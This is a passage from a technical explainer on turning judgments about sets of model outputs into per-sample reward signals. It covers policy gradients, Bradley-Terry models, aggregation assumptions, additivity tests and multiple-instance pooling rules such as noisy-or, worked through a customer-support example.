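# Turning judgments about sets of model outputs into per-sample reward signals

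## What a judgment about a set is and what training needs

Developers improve language models partly by having people or other AI systems judge the models' outputs. One judgment often covers several outputs together, for example that a batch contains a bad reply or that one group of replies is better than another. The training step, however, needs a number for each output. Researchers have worked on parts of the problem of turning such judgments into these numbers, under names such as multiple-instance learning and credit assignment.

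Suppose a company has a language model that writes replies to customers, and a judge who reads the replies eight at a time. Each complete reply is a *sample*. The eight together are a *set* (papers also write bag, group, batch or cluster), and whatever the judge reports about the eight is the *set verdict*. Say the judge reports that "at least one of these is bad". If every reply is either good or bad, there are 256 possible combinations for the eight, and the verdict rules out only the one in which all eight are good. The company wants fewer bad replies, but it doesn't know which replies to discourage.

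### What an update does with one number

The model under training is the *policy*. For a given customer message it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and it writes by drawing from that distribution. In the standard set-up that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, one reward covers the whole reply, so the reply counts as a single action even though it contains hundreds of words. The basic update, called a policy gradient, then has this form:

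change in parameters ∝ A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the customer's message, y is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that reply. The gradient term is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the reply more likely. The update makes the reply more likely when A(y), the *advantage*, is positive and less likely when it is negative.

The advantage is usually the reward minus a baseline, and the simplest baseline is an average of recent rewards. If the policy writes four replies to one message, with rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the average is 0.4 and the advantages are 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. Without the subtraction, the update would also push up the third reply's probability, even though its reward is below average. As Lambert explains, a baseline that doesn't depend on the reply makes each update less noisy without changing the expected update.

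Suppose that, instead of four separate rewards, the judge gives the four replies a single score of 0.4 as a set, and that sets of replies to this message usually score 0.1. The easiest method is *broadcasting*, which gives every member the set's score. All four replies then have an advantage of 0.3, so the update makes the worst one more likely along with the best. These errors tend to cancel over very many independently drawn sets, because a bad reply also lowers the scores of the other sets it appears in, but any single update is still noisy.

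In the ordinary case a *reward model* supplies the rewards: a learned function that takes a message and a reply and returns a score. Developers usually fit it to comparisons, in which a judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*. In that model the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference of their scores:

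P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the judge should prefer A about 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's actual picks probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of each pick's predicted probability. Here, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, and a pick of B pushes the two scores towards each other.

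Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would have predicted the same picks. Fang and colleagues note that the model determines utilities only up to an added constant, so the support desk can't tell from comparisons alone whether a reply is good enough to send.

### Five forms of verdict

Set verdicts come in a handful of forms. The table gives each one as the support judge might report it.

| Form | The judge's report | What stays open | Usual procedure |
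|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | "At least one of these eight is bad" | Which reply, and how many | Multiple-instance learning |
| Average or share | "Two of these eight are bad" | Which two, out of 28 possible pairs | Learning from label proportions |
| Preference between groups | "Group 1 is better than group 2" | Whether one reply or all of them made the difference | A Bradley-Terry model on group scores |
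| Ranking of the members | "Reply 3 is best, then 7, then 1 …" | Whether even the best one is good enough | The Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings |
| Score during reinforcement learning | "These eight answers to one customer earn 0.6 for quality and variety" | What each reply contributed | Set reinforcement learning, or re-scoring of subsets |

The form of a judgment largely determines the training procedure. For the first four forms, a model scores every sample, a rule combines the scores into a prediction of the verdict, and training corrects the model when the prediction and verdict disagree. The prediction therefore has to be the same kind of thing as the verdict, so a share requires an average of predicted probabilities, and a group preference requires a comparison of two combined scores. The combining rule rests on an *aggregation assumption*, a belief about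 how the members' individual qualities produce the verdict. If this assumption is wrong, the per-sample scores can be wrong even when the judge made no mistakes.

Research examples of the yes-or-no form often come from outside the judging of replies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find errors in mathematical reasoning using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Its "bag" is one chain of reasoning and its "instances" are the successively longer beginnings of that chain, so the whole set lies inside a single output. The paper treats a chain as wrong if and only if at least one of its beginnings contains an error, which is the same logic as the support judge's flag.

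Election results are the standard illustration of a share. A region publishes the percentage that voted for each party but keeps individual ballots secret, and an analyst wants to predict how a single person votes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* and stress that the goal is still a predictor for individual items, as in ordinary classification, but with coarser supervision.

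*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for training simulated robots with preferences between groups. The judge sees two groups of short video clips and says which is closer to the wanted behaviour. Language-model work used rankings earlier. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, people ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. Lambert describes how its developers split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs.

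The last form arises inside the training loop, where the policy writes several answers to one prompt and a scoring rule rates them as a set. In *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), the score is the average reward of the answers multiplied by a measure of how varied their reasoning strategies are, so four answers with an average reward of 0.75 and a diversity of 0.5 receive a joint score of 0.375. A language model does part of the judging by sorting the answers by strategy. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the name "set reinforcement learning" for training on such scores, and reserved it for objectives that don't reduce to a reward on single outputs. *SPIRAL* (2026) uses the same framework with a set score that needs no diversity function.

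### Why anyone judges sets

A verdict on each reply would be more informative, and the company should ask for one if the support judge can give it at little extra cost. There are three common reasons this doesn't happen.

One reason to collect judgments about sets is that they make better use of the judge's time. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) let a person label whole regions of a simulated robot's state space at once. Agents trained this way performed much better for the same amount of labelling time. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports that comparing groups of an agent's trajectories was 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs, and less ambiguous for the judge, because the difference between two groups is easier to see.

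The most detailed evidence on time comes from Kompatscher and colleagues. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a simulated hopping robot, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with pairwise comparison and 21 minutes with the group interface. They produced 86.7% more preferences on average with the group interface, and 10.8% of those preferences contradicted the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. They also found the group interface more demanding to use. Robots trained with group feedback did better on average, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

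Part of the gain behind the 86.7% figure comes from counting, because the software turned each verdict on two groups into several pairwise preferences. When the same researchers held the number of preferences equal in a simulation, comparing groups picked by an algorithm produced worse robots than comparing plain pairs. Letting a simulated judge pick the groups produced better robots than either method, though its lead over pairs fell just short of significance, and the judge picked groups by their true average rewards, which no real judge knows. Group verdicts do seem to save time, but a good part of the benefit depends on which groups the judge compares.

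The saving may also not carry over to text. A judge can take in many robot clips almost at a glance, whereas eight support replies take about eight times as long to read as one. Kompatscher and colleagues suspect that their design would scale poorly to a range of behaviour as large as a language model's. The support judge mostly saves the effort of deciding and recording eight separate verdicts.

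Another reason is that individual labels are unavailable. Sometimes they exist but must stay private, as with ballots, or when a company promises customers who rate their support conversations that it will learn only the weekly percentage who were satisfied. Ma and colleagues note a similar arrangement in online advertising, where platforms group users by predefined attributes. In other cases, labels are too expensive to collect. Jia and colleagues work with reasoning chains, where checking a final answer is cheap but paying people to mark every step is prohibitively expensive.

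The third reason differs from the first two because better labelling couldn't remove it. Some properties exist only in a set. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to produce a random digit. A 3 is no better than a 5, but a model that answers 3 most of the time is doing the task badly. The paper's other example is an image generator asked for "a software engineer". A picture of either a man or a woman is fine, but a hundred pictures with hardly any women show a bias.

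Suppose two customers report the same fault to a support desk, and one receives a voucher while the other receives an apology. Either reply might be acceptable on its own, and a judge can detect the inconsistency only by reading both. Similarly, if a support agent asks the model for five alternative replies and gets one reply in five wordings, the judge can detect the lack of variety only by comparing them.

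### A reward model, or credit for one step

"A number for each sample" can mean two things, and confusing them causes mistakes. One is the score from a reusable reward model. The company collects verdicts on sets, fits a function that scores single replies, and applies it to replies that no judge has seen. The other is *credit*, the part of one set's score that training attributes to each of its eight replies. Credit is used for a single update, and the next update starts again with new replies.

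The usual argument for a reusable model is that it saves human time. The early paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) pointed out that reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical to use a person directly as the reward function. Fitting a reward function to human comparisons instead reduced the person's time to between fifteen minutes and five hours on most of the paper's tasks.

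That only works if a sample's value stays fixed as the policy changes, and for a set property such as variety it doesn't. Suppose the support judge compares pairs of replies to the same complaint and scores a pair 1 if the replies take different approaches and 0 otherwise. If the policy offers a refund 90% of the time and a repair 10% of the time, a refund reply scores 0.1 on average, the chance that its partner offers a repair, and a repair reply scores 0.9. Training on these scores rightly makes repairs more common. But once the policy offers repairs 70% of the time, a refund reply is worth 0.7 and a repair reply 0.3.

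A reward model fitted at the start would still score them 0.1 and 0.9. Without refitting, it would keep rewarding repairs until the policy produced nothing else. Every pair would then score 0, which is worse than the policy's starting average of 0.18. The best policy splits evenly between the two approaches and averages 0.5. Orney and colleagues note more generally that one can always define a per-sample reward as the expected score of a set that contains the sample, but that this reward depends on the policy and is not a fixed external target.

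The difficulty goes away when the set's score is *additive*, meaning that it is the sum of a fixed value for each member. Ordinary quality is often close to additive. A reply that quotes the wrong refund deadline is wrong whatever the other seven replies contain, so the company can reasonably train a reward model on flags, shares and group preferences about such errors. For variety or consistency, the company can still learn a reusable function that scores whole sets, but it then has to recompute each reply's credit at every training step.

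A further reason to keep the two apart is that a reward model's score is a prediction, whereas credit sounds like a statement about causes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, warns against combining predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified number called "credit". Most of those papers divide a reward among the steps of a single attempt at a task, but the warning also applies to sets. If a reward model gives reply 5 the lowest score in a flagged batch, reply 5 is the most likely cause of the flag. To find out whether it was the cause, the company would have to replace that reply, keep the other seven, and run the judge again.

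## Deciding what a verdict on a set implies about its members

When the support judge flags a set of eight replies, the company has to work out why. One bad reply may have been enough, or it may have taken three. Every reply may also have been fine by itself, with the judge flagging the set because two customers with the same fault got different offers. The company would reward the same eight replies differently in each case, so it has to choose an aggregation assumption before it fits anything.

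Preferences between sets raise the same problem. Suppose set 1 contains seven replies of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.1, while all eight replies in set 2 have quality 0.7. A judge who goes by the average prefers set 1 (0.8 against 0.7), but a judge who goes by the worst reply prefers set 2. If the company mistakes the second judge's preference for a comparison of averages, it will lower the scores of all the replies in set 1, including the seven that are better than anything in set 2.

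Here the company has one judgment about several samples, which is a different problem from combining several judges' labels on the same reply. When judges disagree about a single reply, the company can take a majority vote or give more weight to the more reliable judges.

### The main assumptions

In the table, n is the number of replies in the set, V is the verdict, and qᵢ is the numerical quality of reply i. For yes-or-no judgments, bᵢ is 1 if reply i is bad and 0 if it is fine.

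| Assumption | Formula | Everyday example | What one verdict reveals about one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any: the set is bad if one member is | V = 1 if b₁ + … + bₙ ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | One rotten egg spoils the omelette | "Not bad" clears every member; "bad" leaves each one in doubt |
| All: the set is good only if every member is | V = (1 − b₁) × … × (1 − bₙ) | A chain holds only if every link holds | "Good" clears every member; "not good" leaves each one in doubt |
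| Average or share | V = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n, or the same with b | A class's average exam mark | Very little, unless the share is 0% or 100% |
| Sum | V = q₁ + … + qₙ | A supermarket bill | The same as an average, if the size of the set is known |
| Maximum | V = the largest qᵢ | In the long jump, only the best attempt counts | No member is better than V, and at least one equals it |
| Threshold count | V = 1 if b₁ + … + bₙ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | One car on a road is not a traffic jam, but many are | Nothing certain, if t is between 2 and n − 1 |
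| Property of the mix | For example, V = number of distinct kinds / n | A football team needs a goalkeeper as well as strikers | Something about how it compares with the others, but not how good it is alone |

The "any" and "all" rows describe the same rule, because if one bad reply makes a set bad, then a set is good only if every reply in it is good. Under the opposite rule, one good reply makes a set good even if the others are bad. This rule fits when a human agent will pick the best of eight drafts and discard the rest, so the right assumption there is that the set's score is the maximum of its replies' scores.

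The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) calls the "any" rule the standard assumption. It uses "collective assumption" for every rule in which more than one member determines the label, and the traffic jam is one of its examples. Another is recognising a beach in a photograph, which has to contain both sand and water because sand alone suggests a desert and water alone suggests the sea. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) gives a formula that covers such cases. For every kind k, the number of members of that kind, cₖ, must reach a minimum tₖ. A beach needs at least one patch of sand and one of water. With a single kind and a minimum of one, the formula becomes the "any" rule. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) traces this hierarchy of rules to work by Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer in 2003, which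 also included count-based rules that can set an upper limit as well as a minimum.

What a flag on a set implies about each reply depends on the judge's rule for flagging. Suppose 10% of the model's replies are bad, independently of one another, and the judge sees them in sets of eight. If one bad reply is enough for a flag, the judge flags 57% of sets, and a flag raises the chance that a given reply is bad from 10% to 17.6%. If the judge flags only sets with two or more bad replies, a flag raises that chance to 27.9%. An unflagged set contains no bad replies under the first rule, but under the second, each reply in it still has a 5.9% chance of being bad.

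A judge's verdict may also fall between the average and the "any" rule. *Mapping the Internet* (2021) describes a weighted average in which each member's weight sets how much it affects the verdict. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on bad members gives the "any" rule. With one bad reply in eight, the verdict is 0.125 under equal weights and 1 if the bad reply has all the weight. A judge who remembers the worst reply more vividly than the rest would report a value between these.

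Under most of these rules, one verdict reveals little about any one reply, but many verdicts on different sets can reveal a lot. In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) worked out what a learner can recover from unlimited data. Averages are enough to identify the values of individual members. Comparisons of which member is higher identify those values only up to an added constant, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge reports only whether two replies have the same tone, a learner can at best sort replies into two groups, without knowing which group is formal.

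These results depend on two conditions that a company can easily break. First, the verdict must depend on the replies only through the quality the company wants to learn, which fails if the judge also marks down sets that take a long time to read. Second, the replies' qualities must be independent of each other given their content. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may fail when data arrive group by group, because members of the same group tend to be alike. Eight replies from the morning of a service outage would be such a group.

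The simplest way to settle the rule is to write it into the judge's instructions. The company can then check that the judge follows it, using sets in which the quality of each reply is already known. The "any" rule fits if the judge flags sets with only one bad reply, but not if it flags a set only when at least three are bad.

A weaker check is to fit a model under each rule and keep the one that best predicts the judge's flags. A model that attributes a flag to the wrong reply still predicts the flag correctly. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both label every set correctly, although only one labels every member correctly. They also report that, in earlier comparisons, the best method for labelling sets was rarely the best for labelling members.

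### Testing whether members' values add up

If the judge gives numerical scores, the company can test whether the set function is additive by asking about a few subsets. The gain from adding reply A should be the same whether reply B or reply C is already there:

f(A, B) − f(B) = f(A, C) − f(C)

Here f is the judge's score for the replies in the brackets. The next table shows two cases. In the first, the three replies go to three different customers, and the judge counts how many questions they answer correctly. In the second, the replies are alternatives for one customer, and the judge scores how useful the set of options is. A and B offer a refund, while C offers a repair.

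| Replies shown | Questions answered correctly | Usefulness as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 7 | 4 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 8 | 5 |

The counts pass the test because A always adds 4, whether it is alone, beside B (7 − 3 = 4), beside C (5 − 1 = 4) or beside both. The company can therefore use 4, 3 and 1 as the rewards for A, B and C. The usefulness scores fail because A adds 4 − 3 = 1 beside B but 5 − 1 = 4 beside C. Reply A adds little when the customer already has a refund offer, so no single number for A fits both cases.

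B and C should differ, or the test can pass by accident. If all three replies offered the same refund equally well, A would add nothing to either B or C, so the two gains would match. Asking about A by itself would reveal the problem, because A is worth 4 alone.

Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, give the general form of the test. For any two sets S and T, the scores should satisfy

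f(S) + f(T) = f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

where S ∪ T contains every reply that is in either set and S ∩ T contains those in both. They prove that this equation holds for all sets exactly when the score is a constant plus a sum of fixed member values. The constant is the score of the empty set, and each member's value is its score alone minus that constant. Adding members one at a time then gives the score of any larger set. A judge who gives every set two points for a tidy layout adds such a constant, and it does no harm because it affects every set equally. The company can find it without asking about an empty set, as f(A) + f(B) − f(A, B).

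Averages fail the test, but harmlessly. With the counts above, a judge who reported averages would give A and B together 3.5, and A and C together 2.5. The gain from A would be 0.5 beside B and 1.5 beside C. Multiplying each average by the size of its set restores the sums, so both gains are 4 again. The company should do this before concluding that anything is wrong.

Real scores are also noisy. The test uses four scores, so if each can be off by half a point, the two gains can differ by up to two points even when the true values add up exactly. Feige and colleagues prove the same fourfold bound for their equation. Noise of this size can't explain the three-point gap in the usefulness scores, but it could explain a one-point gap, in which case the company should ask the judge again and average the answers.

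Checking a few subsets can refute additivity but can't prove it. Eight replies form 255 non-empty subsets and 3,025 pairs of subsets with no member in common, and the judge will see only a handful. Even a complete check would usually find small deviations. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) limits their combined effect. Suppose an empty set scores 0, and splitting any set into two parts never changes the total score by more than Δ. Then each member can be given a fixed value so that the values in any set sum to within about 18.7Δ of that set's score. Earlier work showed that no general guarantee can be better than 3Δ. If Δ is 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the worst-case error is therefore at most 1.9 points. It is reassuring that this bound doesn't grow with the number of members, but it is too loose to replace a check on the sets the company cares about.

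Additivity does fail in practice. In *CASI*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a search advertising system in which a language model writes five search queries for each request. The system merges the adverts that the queries find, then runs an auction. A query that is useful alone can be redundant if another finds the same adverts. For 1,200 requests, the researchers replayed the auction for the subsets of queries and found that a query's contribution depended substantially on which others were present. If the values were additive, each query would contribute the same amount in every subset, and every standard way of splitting the score, including Shapley values, would give the same result.

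Members of a set can also be more useful together than individually. *SPIRAL* scores a set by the expected quality of the final answer the model writes after reading several of its own attempts. An attempt that doesn't reach the right answer can still contain an idea needed to complete another attempt.

Replies can have a fixed quality even when a rule fails the test. The "any" rule also fails, because adding a bad reply to a clean set produces a flag, while adding it to a set that is already flagged changes nothing. The reply is equally bad in both sets. The company can still learn a score for each reply if it fits the scores through the right rule, and the same is true for a maximum or a threshold count. It also helps to ask whether the judge can rate a reply without seeing the others, which is possible for a wrong refund deadline but not for variety.

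### When no fixed reward can replace the set verdict

Suppose the policy writes two replies to the same message, and the judge wants one formal and one informal. The pair scores 1 if the judge gets that and 0 otherwise. If p is the chance that the policy writes a formal reply, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

because either reply can be the formal one. The expected score is highest at p = 1/2. As with the pairs of refund and repair replies, a reply's value is the chance that its partner differs, so a formal reply is worth 1 − p, an informal one is worth p, and both values change with the policy.

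Fixed rewards can't train a policy to use each tone half the time. Suppose a formal reply always gets reward a and an informal one always gets b. If p is the probability of a formal reply, the expected reward is ap + b(1 − p), which is linear in p. When a and b differ, the maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, so training drives the policy towards a single tone. When they are equal, every value of p gives the same expected reward, so training doesn't push p towards 1/2.

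*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* states the general condition. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, and let f be the score of n replies drawn independently from the policy. The problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if there is a function g of a single reply, independent of θ, such that for every policy

E[f(y₁, …, yₙ)] = E[g(y)]

where E means the average over the policy's draws. If f is the average of the replies' individual rewards, then g is simply that reward. For other scores, the average that Orney and colleagues take over the sets containing a reply still serves as a per-sample reward:

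g_θ(y) = E[f(y, y₂, …, yₙ)]

This reward may depend on θ, as 1 − p does in the example.

For pairs, a short calculation shows which scores pass, provided the order of the replies doesn't matter. If a policy always writes reply a, both draws are a, so g(a) has to equal f(a, a). If a policy writes a or b with equal probability, the condition becomes

¼ f(a, a) + ½ f(a, b) + ¼ f(b, b) = ½ g(a) + ½ g(b)

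Substituting f(a, a) = g(a) and f(b, b) = g(b) gives f(a, b) = (g(a) + g(b)) / 2, so the score of a pair must be the average of two fixed values. In the tone example, two formal replies score 0, and two informal ones also score 0. A mixed pair would then have to score 0, but it scores 1.

The same holds for larger sets. Halmos (1946) proved in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* that two functions of n independent draws are identical if neither depends on the order of the draws and both have the same expected value under every distribution. The average of g over the replies is one such function, so a set score that meets the condition must equal it. When all sets are the same size, this average is a sum divided by a constant, so only scores that add up a fixed value for each member meet the condition.

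A maximum doesn't pass, but this matters less than it does for tone. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, and a set of n answers scores 1 if at least one is right. If p is the chance that an answer is right, Orney and colleagues calculate that a right answer has an advantage of (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight answers, this is 0.43 when p is 0.1 but only 0.004 when p is 0.5, because another answer is then almost certainly right too. An ordinary reward of 1 for each right answer would give advantages of 0.9 and 0.5. Although the two objectives give very different advantages, a policy that always gives a right answer is best under both. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) also note in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that scoring a set by its best member never requires a policy to randomise, as long as a single reward function scores all the answers.

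A fixed reward cannot specify the best policy for tone. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a broad class of problems. Any fixed reward has at least one best policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, but some goals, such as acting as unpredictably as possible, require a policy that randomises.

The company should also ask why it wants variety, because the reason may be uncertainty about the customer. Suppose half of the customers want a formal reply and half want an informal one, the company can't tell which, and it scores a pair by whichever reply suits the customer better. The expected score is ½ + p(1 − p), which is again highest at p = 1/2. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for sets of two or more replies. If several reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different reply, the only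 optimal policy produces each of those replies equally often. The judge can then rate single replies once for each type of customer, which is easier than rating the variety of a set.

When the goal is a particular mix of outputs, the remedy is a reward that changes during training. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train models to produce each outcome with a stated probability. They calculate each sample's reward by subtracting its outcome's share among the other samples in the group from that outcome's target share, then doubling the result. If the company wants 30% of replies to be formal and five out of eight are, each formal reply has four formal ones among the other seven and earns 2 × (0.30 − 0.57) = −0.54. If only one of the eight is formal, that reply earns 0.60. In one of the paper's tests, a small model had to simulate a coin that should land heads 0.5% of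 the time. Training lowered the probability it gave heads from 67.8% to 4.1%.

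## When a set is flagged because it contains at least one bad output

Learning from flags under the "any" rule is the standard problem of *multiple-instance learning*, the branch of machine learning that fits models to labels on sets. The problem got its name from drug design. Sabato and Tishby explain in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) that a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if at least one of them binds to a target. Chemists can measure whether the molecule binds, but not which shape did it. Dietterich and colleagues formulated the problem this way in 1997. Viola, Platt and Zhang trace the idea in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection* to a 1990 system by Keeler and colleagues, which was trained to read handwritten ZIP codes without labels for where each digit was in the image.

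For the support judge, a bad reply corresponds to the shape that binds. If the judge never misses a bad reply, the company can correctly label all 20 replies in an unflagged set as good. Multiple-instance methods therefore differ mainly in how they handle flagged sets, where any of the replies could be bad.

### Copying the set's label to every member

The simplest method gives every reply the label of its set and then trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose 5% of replies are bad, independently of one another, and the judge reads them in sets of 20. The chance of a flag is

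1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A thousand sets contain 20,000 replies, of which 1,000 are bad. About 642 sets are flagged, and they contain about 12,830 replies, including all 1,000 bad ones. Only 7.8% of the replies labeled "bad" are bad, and 59% of all the copied labels are wrong.

These labels are more useful than they look. A bad reply always lands in a flagged set, while a good reply does so only if one of the other 19 is bad, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62. A flexible model with enough data would therefore learn a score of 1 for replies that are certainly bad and 0.62 for replies that are certainly good. With the usual cut-off of 0.5 it would call every reply bad, yet it would rank them correctly. If q is the chance that a reply with a given content is bad, its copied-label score c is

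c = q + 0.62 × (1 − q)

so the company can recover q as (c − 0.62) / 0.38. A score of 0.81 means an even chance that the reply is bad. A policy update doesn't even need this correction, because subtracting a baseline removes the 0.62 and the factor of 0.38 shrinks every advantage equally.

Doran and Ray (2014) proved in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* that copying each set's label to its members can produce a good ranking under much weaker conditions than independence. They measured ranking by the chance that a random positive member scores above a random negative one. In one synthetic test, where 90% of the negative members carried the wrong label, a standard linear classifier still reached 95% on this measure with enough data, while its accuracy stayed below 50.2%. On 12 problems of finding objects in photographs, label copying was poor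 at labelling image regions but ranked them about as well as the best purpose-built methods. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, a fuller treatment, supports the ranking result with 55 data sets.

Large sets weaken the signal. At a 5% error rate, the judge would flag 99.4% of sets of 100 replies, and the average scores of good and bad replies would differ by only 0.006. A single verdict carries the most information when about half the sets are flagged, which at this error rate happens with about 14 replies per set. Smaller sets still give more information per reply read, so larger ones only make sense if recording verdicts takes real effort.

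Replies that aren't independent cause a different problem. Suppose that 20% of replies are bad during a service outage, and the judge reads them in the order the model wrote them. A good reply from the outage then has a 98.6% chance of landing in a flagged set, compared with 62% for a good reply on an ordinary day. The classifier would learn that apologising for an outage is nearly as bad as quoting a wrong refund deadline. The company can prevent this by shuffling replies from different days before forming the sets.

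Label copying may still do reasonably well when shuffling isn't possible. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (Kozdoba, Moroshko and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is useful when the data are unbalanced and the classifiers are flexible enough. The paper also finds that greater imbalance makes label copying more resistant to dependence between members of a set, and that its known failures with linear classifiers are much less likely with neural networks.

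### Sharing the blame by current suspicion

Label copying treats all 20 replies in a flagged set alike, even when the model already rates one of them as likely to be bad. Most other methods use the model's current estimate of the chance that each reply is bad, called the reply's *suspicion*, p. A *pooling rule* combines the suspicions into P, the predicted chance that the set is flagged.

The *noisy-or* rule follows from treating the replies as independent. A set avoids a flag only if every reply in it is fine, so

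P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The model calculates each suspicion from a raw score s, as p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). After a flag, training tries to increase log P. The effect of one reply's raw score on log P is the product of three factors:

∂ log P / ∂sⱼ = (1 / P) × ((1 − P) / (1 − pⱼ)) × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = pⱼ × (1 − P) / P

The first factor comes from the logarithm, the second is the chance that all the other replies are fine, and the third is the slope of the curve that turns scores into suspicions. Since (1 − P) / P is the same for every reply in the set, the update to each reply's score is proportional to its current suspicion, pⱼ. After a clean verdict, training increases log(1 − P) instead, and the same steps give an update of −pⱼ, exactly what the reply would get if the judge had read it alone and called it fine.

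Suppose five replies have suspicions of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that all are fine is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328, so the chance that at least one is bad, P, is 0.672, and (1 − P) / P is 0.488. If the judge flags the set, the first reply's score gets a push of 0.244 and each of the others gets 0.049. The first reply therefore gets 56% of the total push and the others get 11% each.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that reply j is bad given the flag is pⱼ / P, which is 0.74 for the first reply and 0.15 for each of the others. The push is the difference between this revised chance and the original pⱼ. The revised chances add up to 1.34 because more than one reply may be bad. The company can use them to set rewards for the current update, for instance by subtracting each from 1, which gives the first reply 0.26 and the others 0.85. For a new reply that no judge has read, it can use 1 − p from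 the trained model.

The *maximum* rule sets P equal to the highest suspicion in the set, so only the most suspected reply gets a push. Keeler's group used a more competitive rule than noisy-or, which shares the blame in proportion to each reply's odds, p / (1 − p). If S is the sum of the odds in a set, then P = S / (1 + S). Jia and colleagues, whose model finds errors in mathematical reasoning, use a *softmax-weighted sum*:

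P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wⱼ is proportional to e^(pⱼ/α)

As α grows, this rule moves from close to the maximum to close to a plain average. The table compares the pushes on the raw scores of the five replies above, where a positive push raises suspicion of a reply. The pushes in the last row are calculated with the weights held fixed.

| Method | P | Flagged: the 0.5 reply | Flagged: each 0.1 reply | Clean: the 0.5 reply | Clean: each 0.1 reply |
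|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label copying | – | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Noisy-or | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Keeler's rule | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.41 | −0.05 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

In a flagged set, label copying changes scores most for the replies that the model rates least likely to be bad, because they are furthest from the copied label. The maximum rule wastes most of the information in a clean verdict, since it corrects only one reply's score when the verdict applies to all five. Noisy-or corrects every reply in a clean set and still concentrates the correction in a flagged set on the replies rated most likely to be bad, so it is a sensible default for the support desk.

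Viola and colleagues used noisy-or to train a detector to find people in video conferences. For each person, the set consisted of many overlapping windows around the head, and training had to identify the window with the most useful view. At a false positive rate of 10%, noisy-or raised the detection rate by nearly 15% over standard training on tightly labelled windows.

In *attention* pooling, the model turns each reply into a vector, a separate part of the network gives each vector a weight, and a classifier judges the weighted average. Jia and colleagues call it the most widely used form of pooling today. It doesn't directly score how likely each reply is to be bad, so people often read the weights as blame, which is risky. The weights add up to 1 in every set, so some reply gets a high weight even when all of them are fine, and three equally bad replies may get only a third each. The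 weights also don't have to follow the "any" assumption, and several popular multiple-instance models fail simple unit tests that check for it.

### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

In a noisy-or update, suspicion increases more for replies that were already more suspect. Viola and colleagues say the high-scoring members of a set dominate later learning. This helps when the early suspicions are right.

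Suppose they are wrong, and the first of the five replies is fine while the second is bad. If training takes many small steps on this set alone, adjusting the five scores directly, suspicion of the first reply climbs from 0.50 to 0.95, while suspicion of each of the others rises only from 0.10 to 0.15. The model now predicts the flag with 97% confidence, so the push on the second reply has fallen from 0.049 to 0.004.

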